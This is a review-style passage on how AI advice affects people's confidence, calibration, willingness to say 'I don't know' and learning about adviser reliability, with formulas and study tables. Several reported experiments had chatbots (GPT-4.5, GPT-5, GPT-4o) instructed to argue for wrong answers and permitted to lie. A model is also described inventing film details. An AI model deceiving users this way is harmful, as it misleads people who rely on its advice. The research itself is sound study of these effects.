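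Overconfidence falls when people move from hard questions to easy ones, even without AI, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Lower overconfidence with AI therefore doesn't by itself show that AI improved people's calibration. The hard-easy effect arises partly because people can't fully tell which questions are hard. The confidence scale can add to it. On a question with two possible answers, the lowest sensible confidence is 50%, so someone who is purely guessing can only err by rating their confidence too high.

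An assistant that supplies right answers makes a test easier. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, accuracy was 18 points higher with AI and confidence only about 10 points higher. This fits the hard-easy pattern, in which confidence rises less than accuracy as questions get easier. Easier questions could also explain the better calibration curve that Zhang and colleagues found, because they raise accuracy at every level of confidence. To rule out this explanation, researchers could give AI users harder questions, so that both groups get the same share right, and then compare the groups' confidence.

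Because of the hard-easy effect, the amount of overconfidence in an experiment also depends heavily on how difficult its questions are. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five conditions predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and every group underestimated its score on average. The group without AI scored 0.93 of a question higher than predicted, and the group with an ordinary AI assistant scored 0.53 higher. The differences between the five groups were not statistically significant. Overestimation is therefore not a general finding among people who use AI, even setting aside whether AI causes it.

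With the AI, people got many more answers right, but they were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The AUCs for this discrimination, 0.62 and 0.61, are the best support for the phrase "none the wiser", because discrimination is less affected by differences in difficulty.

### How many questions are enough

A short test measures one person's calibration very badly. If someone gets a share p of such questions right in the long run, their score on a test of n questions will typically miss that share by about

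√(p(1 − p)/n)

For someone who gets 65% of questions right on average, the standard error of their score is 19 percentage points with 6 questions, 11 points with 20 and 5 points with 80. On the 20-problem LSAT test, that person could easily score anything from 9 to 17. Their apparent overconfidence would vary by just as much, even if their confidence never changed.

Luck affects averages over a large group much less. With more than 200 people in each group, it cannot explain an overestimate of nearly 4 questions out of 20. Luck matters more when researchers want to say which individuals are overconfident, or whether one person has changed. Very short tests can also make a measure impossible to calculate. AUC is undefined for someone whose answers are all right or all wrong, so *Designing Against Deskilling* excluded 303 of its 704 participants from its analysis of discrimination.

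### Confidence that outlasts the AI

All three trials measured people while the AI was available to them, so none shows whether AI use changes people's confidence when they go back to working alone. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this over a short period. Its 270 participants used details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. In the AI stage, they gave their own prediction and confidence for each question before seeing the AI's. The AI was a simple classifier, not a chatbot. It was right 80% of the time and showed an average confidence of 80.4%.

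People's average confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's. The gap shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when the AI was present, and was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller in the last stage than at the start. People's average accuracy stayed at about 64%. Most of them had started with confidence between 64% and 80%, which was above their accuracy but below the AI's confidence, so moving towards the AI made them more overconfident.

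Half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right. Their shift in the last stage was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The other participants' confidence stayed about as close to the AI's as it had been while they were using the AI.

Everyone in this experiment used an AI, and always the same one, so their confidence might have risen simply because they had become familiar with the task after 80 questions. Li and colleagues reply that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general rise would not explain. But people who happen to give unusually high ratings in one stage tend to give lower ones in the next. That tendency, combined with a general rise, could explain both the overall increase and the decreases among these people. Showing some people an AI with 60% confidence and others an equally accurate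 AI with 90% confidence would show whether the AI's confidence affects theirs.

In one experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) randomly assigned 300 people to plan events, such as a camping trip, with or without advice from a chatbot. People who received advice were more confident in themselves as well as in the AI, and the random assignment makes it much clearer that the advice caused the rise. However, people rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 7, and an event plan is not right or wrong, so the rise could have been justified. There is some reason to doubt that it was, because the researchers had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans and people who relied on the advice often failed to notice. The ratings also came straight after each plan, so they do not show whether the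 extra confidence carried over to tasks without the AI.

### How confidence bands distort calibration error

Li and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, sorting each person's 40 answers per stage into four confidence bands. This method can err in two opposite ways.

Wide bands hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a band, just as they do in average overconfidence. If a person gets ten out of ten answers right at 90% confidence and nine out of ten at 100%, and both sets fall into the same band, their measured calibration error is zero.

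Confidence bands that contain few answers make people look miscalibrated even when they aren't. A perfectly calibrated person who gives ten answers at 70% confidence usually won't get exactly seven right, and the average gap from luck alone is about 11 points. With 40 answers, it is about 6 points. These gaps don't cancel out across bands, because a gap in either direction counts as error.

This matters when comparing people with and without AI. If using an AI leads someone to give nearly every answer the same high confidence, their answers will fall into one large band instead of four small ones. Their measured calibration error can then fall even though their judgement hasn't improved. The Brier score and average overconfidence avoid this problem because they don't use bands. So does the main result of Li and colleagues, which compares people's average confidence with the AI's. Their claim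 that the shift made most people's calibration worse doesn't need bands either, because any rise in confidence makes an already overconfident person more overconfident if their accuracy stays the same.

### Who gains most from AI

If AI use did change people's calibration, it could also change how much they benefit from AI later. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21. About two thirds of participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers used the other half to measure each participant's accuracy and calibration without help. The design avoids several of the problems above because it has many questions per participant, a clear right answer to each, and a difficulty level set after two pilot studies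 to keep answers from bunching at the extremes. Participants also had a financial incentive to state their true beliefs.

Working alone, people were overconfident by 10.6 points on average. The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%. Among people with equal accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained an extra 1.4 points, or about a fifth of the average benefit. People who did poorly at the task and knew they did gained the most, nearly 10 points. More confident people did worse mainly when the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it, while less confident people did worse mainly when it was wrong.

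Noise could in principle have produced this result, because if the test measures accuracy imperfectly, some of the effect of accuracy can be wrongly attributed to calibration. When Caplin and colleagues repeated their analysis with a correction for this error, the estimated effect of calibration became larger, though less precise. Calibration also made no difference to how well people did if they never saw the AI, which is hard to explain if it was only a proxy for skill.

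The trial did not assign people to be well calibrated, however, so some other trait, such as carefulness, might produce both good calibration and good use of AI. Scores on a short intelligence test did not account for the effect. People in the AI group saw the AI's estimates in the second, third, fifth and eighth of eight blocks of photographs, so three of the four blocks that measured their unaided calibration came after they had worked with the AI. If an AI's confidence carries over to its users, those three blocks may partly reflect the AI's effect on their confidence.

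## When AI advice stops people saying "I don't know"

Most tests of calibration require an answer to every question. Outside a test, people who don't know can say so, but an AI that always offers an answer may make them less likely to. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 3,132 people.

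### Six film questions that the AI got wrong

Every participant saw the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make up an answer. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always did. When they asked it which animal is on the bow of the pirates' ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, its replies included a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. The correct answer was a sea monster or a griffin.

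Participants typed their answers and could always decline to answer. The researchers counted blanks, random typing and phrases like "I don't know" as declining, but counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

In each experiment, some people had AI advice and others did not. In Study 1a, the AI group could send each question to a live model. The model failed to reply to about 10% of requests, so Study 1b and all later studies showed one of three stored replies to each question, chosen at random. In Studies 2 to 4, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining to answer. Study 2 also asked people how confident they were after every question. Study 3 dropped the confidence ratings and reminded people of the payment rule on every question. Study 4 repeated Study 3, but the advice appeared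 automatically instead of on request.

| Study | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 35.7% | 6.4% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 43.6% | 2.6% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | Yes | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| 3 | No | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| 3 | Yes | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
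| 4 | No | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| 4 | Yes | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

Press accounts have treated these experiments as one. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The "I don't know" figures come from Study 1b, the accuracy figures combine the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, and the confidence figures come from Study 2 alone. In Study 2, "I don't know" fell only from 17% to 1%, because fewer people said it to begin with. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess. If so, measuring calibration can itself reduce how often people decline to answer.

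The researchers describe the result as an effect of merely having access to AI, but unpaid participants who could ask for advice nearly always read it. They asked on about 5.4 of the six questions in Study 2 and 5.3 in Study 3. This may be why showing the advice automatically in Study 4 made little difference.

### Confidence and copied answers

Study 2 is the only one of the five that allows a comparison of confidence with accuracy. Unpaid participants without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and got 27.6% of the questions right, so they were overconfident by about 2 points. With AI, their confidence was 75.9 and they got 10.0% right, which makes them overconfident by about 66 points. (The scale asked "how confident" people were, not for a probability, so these figures are approximate.)

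Everyone rated their confidence after every question, even when they had answered "I don't know", and it is unclear what a rating means in that case. This ambiguity can't explain much of the rise, though. Even if people without AI had rated every "I don't know" at zero, their average confidence in their actual answers would have been only about 36.

Most unpaid participants seem to have copied the AI, judging by their accuracy. Two of the 18 stored replies, a white football kit and a green turtle, count as right under the researchers' answer key, so someone who copied every reply would have got about 11% right on average. The unpaid AI groups got between 7% and 11%.

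The answer key was lenient in other ways too, accepting green, brown or blue for the turtle and "a car" for Monica's vehicle. So some of the right answers given without AI were probably obvious guesses, not memories of the film. Someone who would have written "a car" but copied "Fiat 500" from the AI went from right to wrong without losing any knowledge.

### What paying for accuracy changed

Payment made people somewhat more careful with the AI. They asked for advice less often, on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2 and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Among people with AI, the share of right answers rose by 5 to 8 percentage points in all three studies. In Study 4, nobody could avoid seeing the advice, so people must have ignored it more often. Some may have looked up the answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record.

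The effect on "I don't know" answers was smaller. With AI, the rate of these answers barely changed in Study 2 and rose by about 6 points in Studies 3 and 4. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people decline to answer more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three studies found clear evidence that it did.

The payment rule also implies a standard for when to decline. Someone who thinks their answer has probability p of being right expects to earn

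10p − 10(1 − p) cents

which is positive only if p is above 50%. In Study 3, paid participants without AI answered 59% of the questions and were right on about 45% of those. With AI, they answered 92% and were right on about 17%. Under the rule, the average person would have lost about 3 cents over six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. Both groups would have done better by declining every question, but people with AI were much further from knowing when to do so.

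### Why abstention matters for scoring

If researchers score only the questions that people answer, an AI that makes people answer more questions also changes which questions are scored. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) explain the problem with a simple model in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*. A person thinks of their best answer to a question, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it only if that probability is above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the answers they give are usually more accurate, but they give fewer right answers in total.

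They tested the model by giving students a general-knowledge test twice. The first time, the students had to answer every question and state their confidence, and the second time they could skip questions. Among students who supplied their own answers instead of choosing from a list, 46.7% of answers were right on the first test. On the second, when the penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one, 76.4% of the answers they gave were right. Accuracy rose because the students left out answers they doubted, not because they had learned anything between tests. Some of the answers they left out were right, so the share of all questions they answered correctly fell to 38.0%.

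The same thing can happen to calibration. Suppose someone has a best guess for each of 100 questions. They are 90% confident in 50 of their guesses, of which 45 are right, and 40% confident in the other 50, of which 10 are right. Without AI, they answer the first 50 and say "I don't know" to the rest. Then a chatbot encourages them to answer all 100 questions but tells them nothing about the questions, so their guesses and confidence stay the same.

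| | Answers 50 questions | Answers all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in answers given | 90% | 65% |
| Share of answers given that are right | 90% | 55% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 10 points |
| Brier score, answers given | 0.09 | 0.145 |
| Brier score, all 100 best guesses | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 40 | 10 |

A study that scored only the answers given would find that the chatbot had made this person overconfident. With different numbers, it could just as easily find an improvement. If the person had got 35 of the first 50 questions right at 90% confidence, and 15 of the other 50 right at 30% confidence, answering all 100 instead of only the first 50 would have cut their overconfidence from 20 points to 10.

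Professional forecasters present a similar problem because they often choose which questions to forecast. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues point out in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (2017) that the Brier score doesn't account for that choice.

The last two rows of the table avoid the problem in different ways. For the Brier score on all 100 guesses, researchers have to ask, as Koriat and Goldsmith did, for a best guess and a confidence level even when someone would prefer to decline. The score then reflects what the person believes, so it doesn't change when people decline less often. Saving time by treating each "I don't know" as a wrong answer given with 0% confidence would be a mistake, because someone who declined every question would then get a perfect score.

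Right answers minus wrong answers, with zero for each "I don't know", measures how well people choose when to answer. It gets worse in the example because the person now attempts questions that they probably can't answer. Researchers can make mistakes more expensive by subtracting c points for each wrong answer instead of one. Answering is then worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above

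c/(1 + c)

The threshold is 50% when the penalty c is 1 and about 91% when c is 10, a value that Koriat and Goldsmith used for some students. A higher penalty might be reasonable in a study of medical questions than in one of film trivia.

In the unpaid groups in Study 3, the simple version of this score is −13 per 100 questions without AI and −77 with it. About 30 points of the fall, a little less than half, come from wrong answers replacing "I don't know", and about 35 come from wrong answers replacing right ones. These are net changes between groups, since nobody answered the questions both with and without AI.

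### Questions chosen because the AI gets them wrong

The main objection to these experiments is that people rarely ask an AI only questions that it gets wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues agree that their results are not an estimate of how accurate AI assistants are. In July 2026 they put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right on the other five. If one of these models had given the advice in the same experiment, it might well have made people more accurate.

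Psychologists had a similar argument about overconfidence decades ago, after Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that people base their confidence on how reliable a clue usually is. *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* gives the example of guessing which of two German cities is larger by checking which one has a soccer team. Among cities with more than 100,000 people, that clue is right 90% of the time. Someone who uses it and says they are 90% sure will seem overconfident if researchers pick too many pairs where the clue is wrong. Unusually hard trivia questions may have made people seem overconfident about GPT-4o in a similar way. In the 1991 experiments, people were overconfident on selected questions but not on randomly sampled ones.

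According to a 2000 review by Juslin, Winman and Olsson, difficulty alone does not explain such differences. The choice of questions can also distort discrimination. In 16 experiments with two-option questions, Koriat (2018) found that people were more confident when right on questions most people got right, but more confident when wrong on questions most people got wrong.

An AI's answer is also usually a reliable clue, so people given good advice might sensibly stop saying "I don't know" because they now have a good answer. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore used wrong advice. They argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the change when the advice is wrong.

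The study can't show that participants trusted AI more than its usual accuracy deserves. Whether it is sensible to follow advice depends on what a person can know about it, and participants were never told which model they were using. Someone who had found chatbots right about most things could reasonably have expected this one to be right too. The design does separate the effect of using AI from any benefit of accurate answers, and it shows that people often fail to notice when an AI has made something up.

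The fall in "I don't know" answers may apply fairly widely, because people who can't tell right advice from wrong would probably react similarly to both, though Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested this. The 66 points of overconfidence don't apply to ordinary use. If people had been just as confident in advice that was right 76% of the time, and had copied all of it, they would have been almost perfectly calibrated on average.

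### The mix a general estimate would need

Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how a mix of right and wrong AI advice affects accuracy and confidence. They gave 359 people seven reasoning problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone, while others could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to about half of the problems and the tempting wrong one to the rest. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the AI got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Average confidence was 65.3% without the AI and 77.0% with it, and did not fall significantly as the AI gave more wrong answers.

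If people reacted in the same way to each right or wrong answer whatever the mix, their accuracy with an AI that is right a share a of the time would be

31.5 + 39.5a

percent. At an even mix, this gives an accuracy of about 51% and an overconfidence of 26 points, compared with 19.5 points for people working alone. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, overconfidence would be only 10 points. The two groups would be equally overconfident if the AI were right about 66% of the time. Above that level, the AI would reduce overconfidence, and below it, the AI would increase it. But people would already get more problems right with the AI than without it once it was right more than about 36% of the time. An AI between those two levels would make people both more accurate and more overconfident.

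A general estimate therefore needs right and wrong advice in the proportions people meet in ordinary use. Researchers could take a random sample of people's factual questions, put them to a current assistant and keep its answers, including the mistakes. *ChatBench* showed why an error rate from a benchmark isn't an adequate substitute.

If the assistant were right 95% of the time, a person who asked 40 questions would see only two wrong answers on average, too few to learn much about how that person handles mistakes. Researchers could include extra questions that the assistant gets wrong, then give each wrong answer less weight so that mistakes still count for 5% of the total. This works only if the extra mistakes don't make people more suspicious of the assistant's other answers. To check, researchers could give a separate group the ordinary mix and compare how the two groups respond to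 right answers.

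## Whether people learn how far to trust an AI adviser

Someone who uses the same AI assistant for months has many chances to find out how reliable it is. If people learn from them, the misjudgements they make in a single session might fade. For decades, psychologists have studied how people learn about human advisers, and researchers have recently applied the psychologists' main method to chatbots.

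### The judge-advisor experiment

In a judge-advisor experiment, a person (the "judge") answers a question, receives advice, and answers again. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had people estimate the dates of historical events, such as the signing of the US constitution, and then revise their estimates after seeing an adviser's. For numerical questions like these, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

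(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses that an event happened in 1750, the adviser says 1790, and the person settles on 1760. They have moved 10 of the 40 years between their guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The true year is 1787, so this person should have moved further, but the weight doesn't show this because it is calculated without the true year.

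The best weight depends on how accurate the two estimates are. If their errors are independent and neither estimate tends to be too high or too low, the best weight is

s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the typical size of the person's error and a is the typical size of the adviser's. When the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, a simple average. When the adviser's errors are half as large, it is 0.8.

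People usually give advice less weight than it deserves, which is called egocentric discounting. *Seeking advice*, a paper on how people sample opinions, describes it as the most consistent finding in the field. *Context of advice* points out that even giving equal weight to one's own opinion and an adviser's can be discounting if the adviser is an expert. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. A chatbot can give its reasons at length, so people may discount its advice less.

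Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people quickly form an opinion of an adviser, and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. Bonaccio and Dalal published a long review of this kind of research in 2006. In 2021, Pescetelli and Yeung found that people can learn which advisers are better even if nobody tells them the right answers, apparently by trusting advisers who confidently agree with them.

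### How far advice should move someone

The weight of advice doesn't suit questions with only two possible answers, because the adviser gives a verdict and not a number. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, provides a benchmark instead. Suppose a person is 70% sure of their answer, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time gives the opposite one. Either the person is right and the adviser wrong (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14), or the person is wrong and the adviser right (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24). The probability that the person is right is now

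0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24) ≈ 0.37

so they should go from 70% sure to 37%, and switch answers. If the adviser had agreed, they should have gone up to 90%. An adviser who is right half the time should not move them at all. In general, a person should switch when the adviser's accuracy is higher than their own confidence. This assumes that their confidence is justified and that the adviser is no more likely to go wrong on the questions they get wrong.

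Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran an experiment that allows a rough comparison with this benchmark. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated how likely each answer was, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then stated new probabilities. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. The model's answers, which the researchers had collected beforehand, were right on three of each person's four questions.

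Before the conversation, people gave the model's answer a 53% chance of being right. By Bayes' rule, an adviser who is right 75% of the time should have raised that to 77%. People raised it to 81%, so on average they did not discount the advice.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by adopting the model's answer every time. They correctly rejected 72 of its 192 wrong answers. Judging from the overall figures, they also rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers, so they lost more by rejecting right answers than they gained by rejecting wrong ones. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation.

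### Five conversations with the same adviser

Four questions give people little chance to learn about an adviser, especially if they don't find out which answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people adjust to an adviser's record. Each of its four experiments began with a set of two-option reasoning questions that many people get wrong (30 questions in each of the first three experiments and 24 in the last). One asks which way a helium balloon in a car moves when the car accelerates forward (the answer is forward). Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%.

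They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, one at a time, and answered each again. The adviser in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, its assigned answer was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's earlier answer, which tested how much they still relied on the adviser. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did.

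The table shows how many people ended up with the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
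| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The percentages differ so much between experiments partly because the researchers chose the fifth question differently. In Experiments 1 and 2, it was one the participant had been unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the question they had been most sure of among those they had answered correctly, so following the adviser always meant giving up a right answer. In Experiment 4, the researchers picked it at random from the questions the participant had answered most confidently, half of which they had answered wrongly.

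Experiment 3 randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, and the adviser's record made a large difference only with feedback. With feedback, people followed the adviser 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Those two groups had 97 people in total, so the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 20 points. The difference therefore doesn't show that people preferred the bad adviser, and a good record could even have helped a little. In Experiment 2, nearly everyone followed the adviser, which left little room for its record to make a difference.

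Trust in the AI started high. In Experiment 4, 83% of people adopted its answer the first time it disagreed with them, before it had a track record. People therefore mostly learned to trust it less, as Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding about reputations would suggest.

Participants' own confidence was often a bad reason to resist the adviser. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. Someone who is 90% sure and hears the opposite from an adviser with 80% accuracy should lower their confidence only to 69% and keep their answer. But if they are right only 55% of the time when they feel that sure, they should lower it to 23% and switch. So even people who know exactly how accurate an adviser is need to be well calibrated about themselves to use its advice well.

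### Why people needed feedback

People who never see the right answers can still compare an adviser's answers with their own. If a person is right a share r of the time, and an adviser is independently right a share a of the time, they will agree on a share

ra + (1 − r)(1 − a)

of two-option questions. A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 66% of questions, and with an adviser who is merely guessing on 50%. Agreement is therefore a clue to accuracy. But for a person who is right only half the time, the formula gives 50% for every adviser, however good or bad.

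Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue. They chose two right and two wrong answers for each participant's first four conversations, and had the adviser agree with two of the four. Their result therefore applies most directly to topics on which people do no better than chance. Without feedback, people might learn more about an AI if they sometimes ask it about things they know well.

People also noticed clues in the adviser's arguments. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations of Experiment 2, people adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. This difference had disappeared by the fifth question, partly because people had been sure of their answers to the first four questions but not the fifth. Across all the experiments, right arguments were about 17 points more persuasive than wrong ones when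 people were 90% confident, but only about 1 point more when they were 50% confident. Doubting a particular answer did not seem to make people doubt the adviser in general.

People's opinions of the adviser were a poor guide to their behaviour. In Experiment 1, people with the always-wrong adviser rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them followed it on the last question. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Their participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Those who discussed the decision with GPT-5.5 rated their adviser as much more trustworthy than did those who discussed it with another person. But donations averaged £25.80 with GPT-5.5, £28.30 with a human adviser and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Both kinds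 of adviser suggested similar amounts, about £36 on average when they named one. No donation is right or wrong, so the study cannot measure calibration.

### Hints and human advisers

Some participants in Experiment 3 saw a one-line hint that stated the supposedly correct answer, with no reasons and no chance to reply. Overall, 17% of them ended up with the adviser's answer on the fifth question, compared with 42% of those who had conversations. With feedback, a good record increased reliance on hints too, from 6% to 25%. There was no clear evidence that the record mattered more in conversation than with hints. People may have learned that a source tends to be right, as they might with a thermometer, while conversation separately made the adviser's answers more persuasive.

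In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and both had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Across all five questions, including those where the adviser agreed with them, people's final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human's 65%. On the fifth question, having a perfect record rather than a mixed one increased reliance on the AI by 35 points. For human advisers, the increase was only 6 points and was not statistically significant.

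This comparison is weak evidence about whether people trust AI more because it is AI. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. What the advisers wrote is a more likely explanation. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages. Even when arguing for the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. People may give an adviser little credit for being right if its explanation was bad.

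### Whether people would have changed their answers anyway

The researchers used participants' own confidence ratings to choose which questions to discuss, which creates a problem called regression to the mean. A rating depends partly on passing influences, such as a misread word or a momentary hunch, and these are likely to have pushed up the highest of someone's 30 ratings. If that person answered again, their highest rating would probably fall and their lowest would probably rise, even without advice.

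None of the four experiments had a condition in which people answered the same questions again without advice, so none measured this drift directly. Jones and colleagues did estimate how often people would switch by chance. If c is a person's confidence as a fraction, they put the chance of switching at

(1 − c)/2

so that someone with no confidence would switch half the time, and someone who was certain never would. This gives about 40% for the fifth question in Experiment 1 and 3% in Experiment 3, well below most of the rates in the table. But the formula relies on the same ratings that the selection distorts. In Experiment 3, people's usual confidence in the chosen answer was probably lower than the rating that got it chosen, so 3% is probably too low. In Experiment 1, the estimate is probably too high for the opposite reason.

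Without feedback, 16% to 19% of people in Experiment 3 switched to the hinted answer. This is probably a rough upper limit on drift alone, because some of them must have been following the hint. The 38% and 48% who switched after conversations are well above that limit.

In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser agreed with people's answers, their confidence moved 8 points away from the shared answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. When the adviser disagreed, their confidence moved 53 points towards its answer. The much smaller shift after agreement could be regression to the mean, although some of these people had also learned from feedback that the adviser was unreliable.

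Drift cannot explain the differences between groups within an experiment. The researchers used the same rule to choose everyone's questions and assigned people to groups at random, so any drift should have been about the same in each group. The finding that people learned much more with feedback therefore stands, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

The same caution applies to changes in confidence. On the fifth question in Experiment 1, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. Average confidence across all the questions was about 65%, so regression to the mean alone should not have raised confidence much above that. The conversations probably caused at least some of the increase. But people may not become this overconfident in ordinary use, because the researchers had picked questions that half of the participants got wrong and told the AI to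 contradict everyone.

### Learning at half speed

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy directly. The 240 participants did three tasks with a simulated AI, which was right 30% of the time at spotting grammar mistakes, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about images. For each of the ten questions in a task, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and the AI's. They then stated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

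How much one result should change a belief depends on how firmly the person holds it. Before each task, the researchers asked people what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. From these replies they worked out n, the number of past observations that the person's starting belief was worth. After the AI's answer to question t, Bayes' rule says that the belief should change by

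(f − m)/(n + t)

where f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and m is what the belief should have been beforehand. Someone who starts at 70%, with a belief worth ten observations, should drop by 6.4 points after one wrong answer.

People moved in the right direction, but only about 0.52 times as far as the rule required. In this example, they would drop by about 3 points. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because people often answered the hypothetical questions inconsistently, and errors in the benchmark make people seem less responsive than they are. The 0.52 estimate comes from the 3,430 updates, out of 7,200 trials, that passed the strictest checks. Looser checks gave estimates between 0.47 and 0.49.

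Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count any such carry-over as a departure from rationality. That seems too strict, because the same AI did all three tasks and people could reasonably expect a system that is good at one thing to be good at others. That expectation was misleading in this experiment, and it can also be misleading with a real assistant whose accuracy varies by subject.

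Slow learning might explain why so many people in Experiment 1 of Jones and colleagues followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times. Suppose someone starts out thinking the adviser is right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as strongly as if it were based on ten observations. After four errors, Bayes' rule would lower their estimate to 57%, and learning at half speed would lower it to about 69%. In either case, they should still follow the adviser when they have no idea of the answer.

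That calculation treats the errors as honest mistakes. An honest adviser with 80% accuracy would make four errors in a row only 0.16% of the time. After four errors, someone who had initially seen even a 1% chance that the adviser was always wrong should be about 86% sure of it, and should choose the opposite of whatever it recommends. Participants in Experiment 1 did suspect something like this, rating the likelihood of honest error at 5.7 on a 7-point scale and deliberate misdirection at 5.9. But they gave these ratings after the last conversation, so the suspicion may have come too late to affect their answers.

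### Experience that doesn't correct beliefs

Experience can also leave people wrong about how useful an AI is. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked people how long short tasks, such as finding a spelling mistake or summarising a paragraph, would take with and without GPT-4o. Respondents expected the AI to save 55.7 seconds on average. When the researchers timed people doing the tasks, the AI saved only 7.5 seconds, and on the easier versions it made them 10 seconds slower.

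In a further experiment, people first did two tasks either with the AI or alone, then chose whether to use it for two easy ones. Those who started with the AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone. Both groups tended to agree that working alone was faster, but those who started with the AI agreed less. This comparison cannot show whether using the AI strengthened the illusion or working alone weakened it, but it suggests that people learned less about which way was faster by using the AI than by working alone. Perhaps this is because someone who uses the AI never sees how long the task would have taken without it.

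### Questions that nobody discussed

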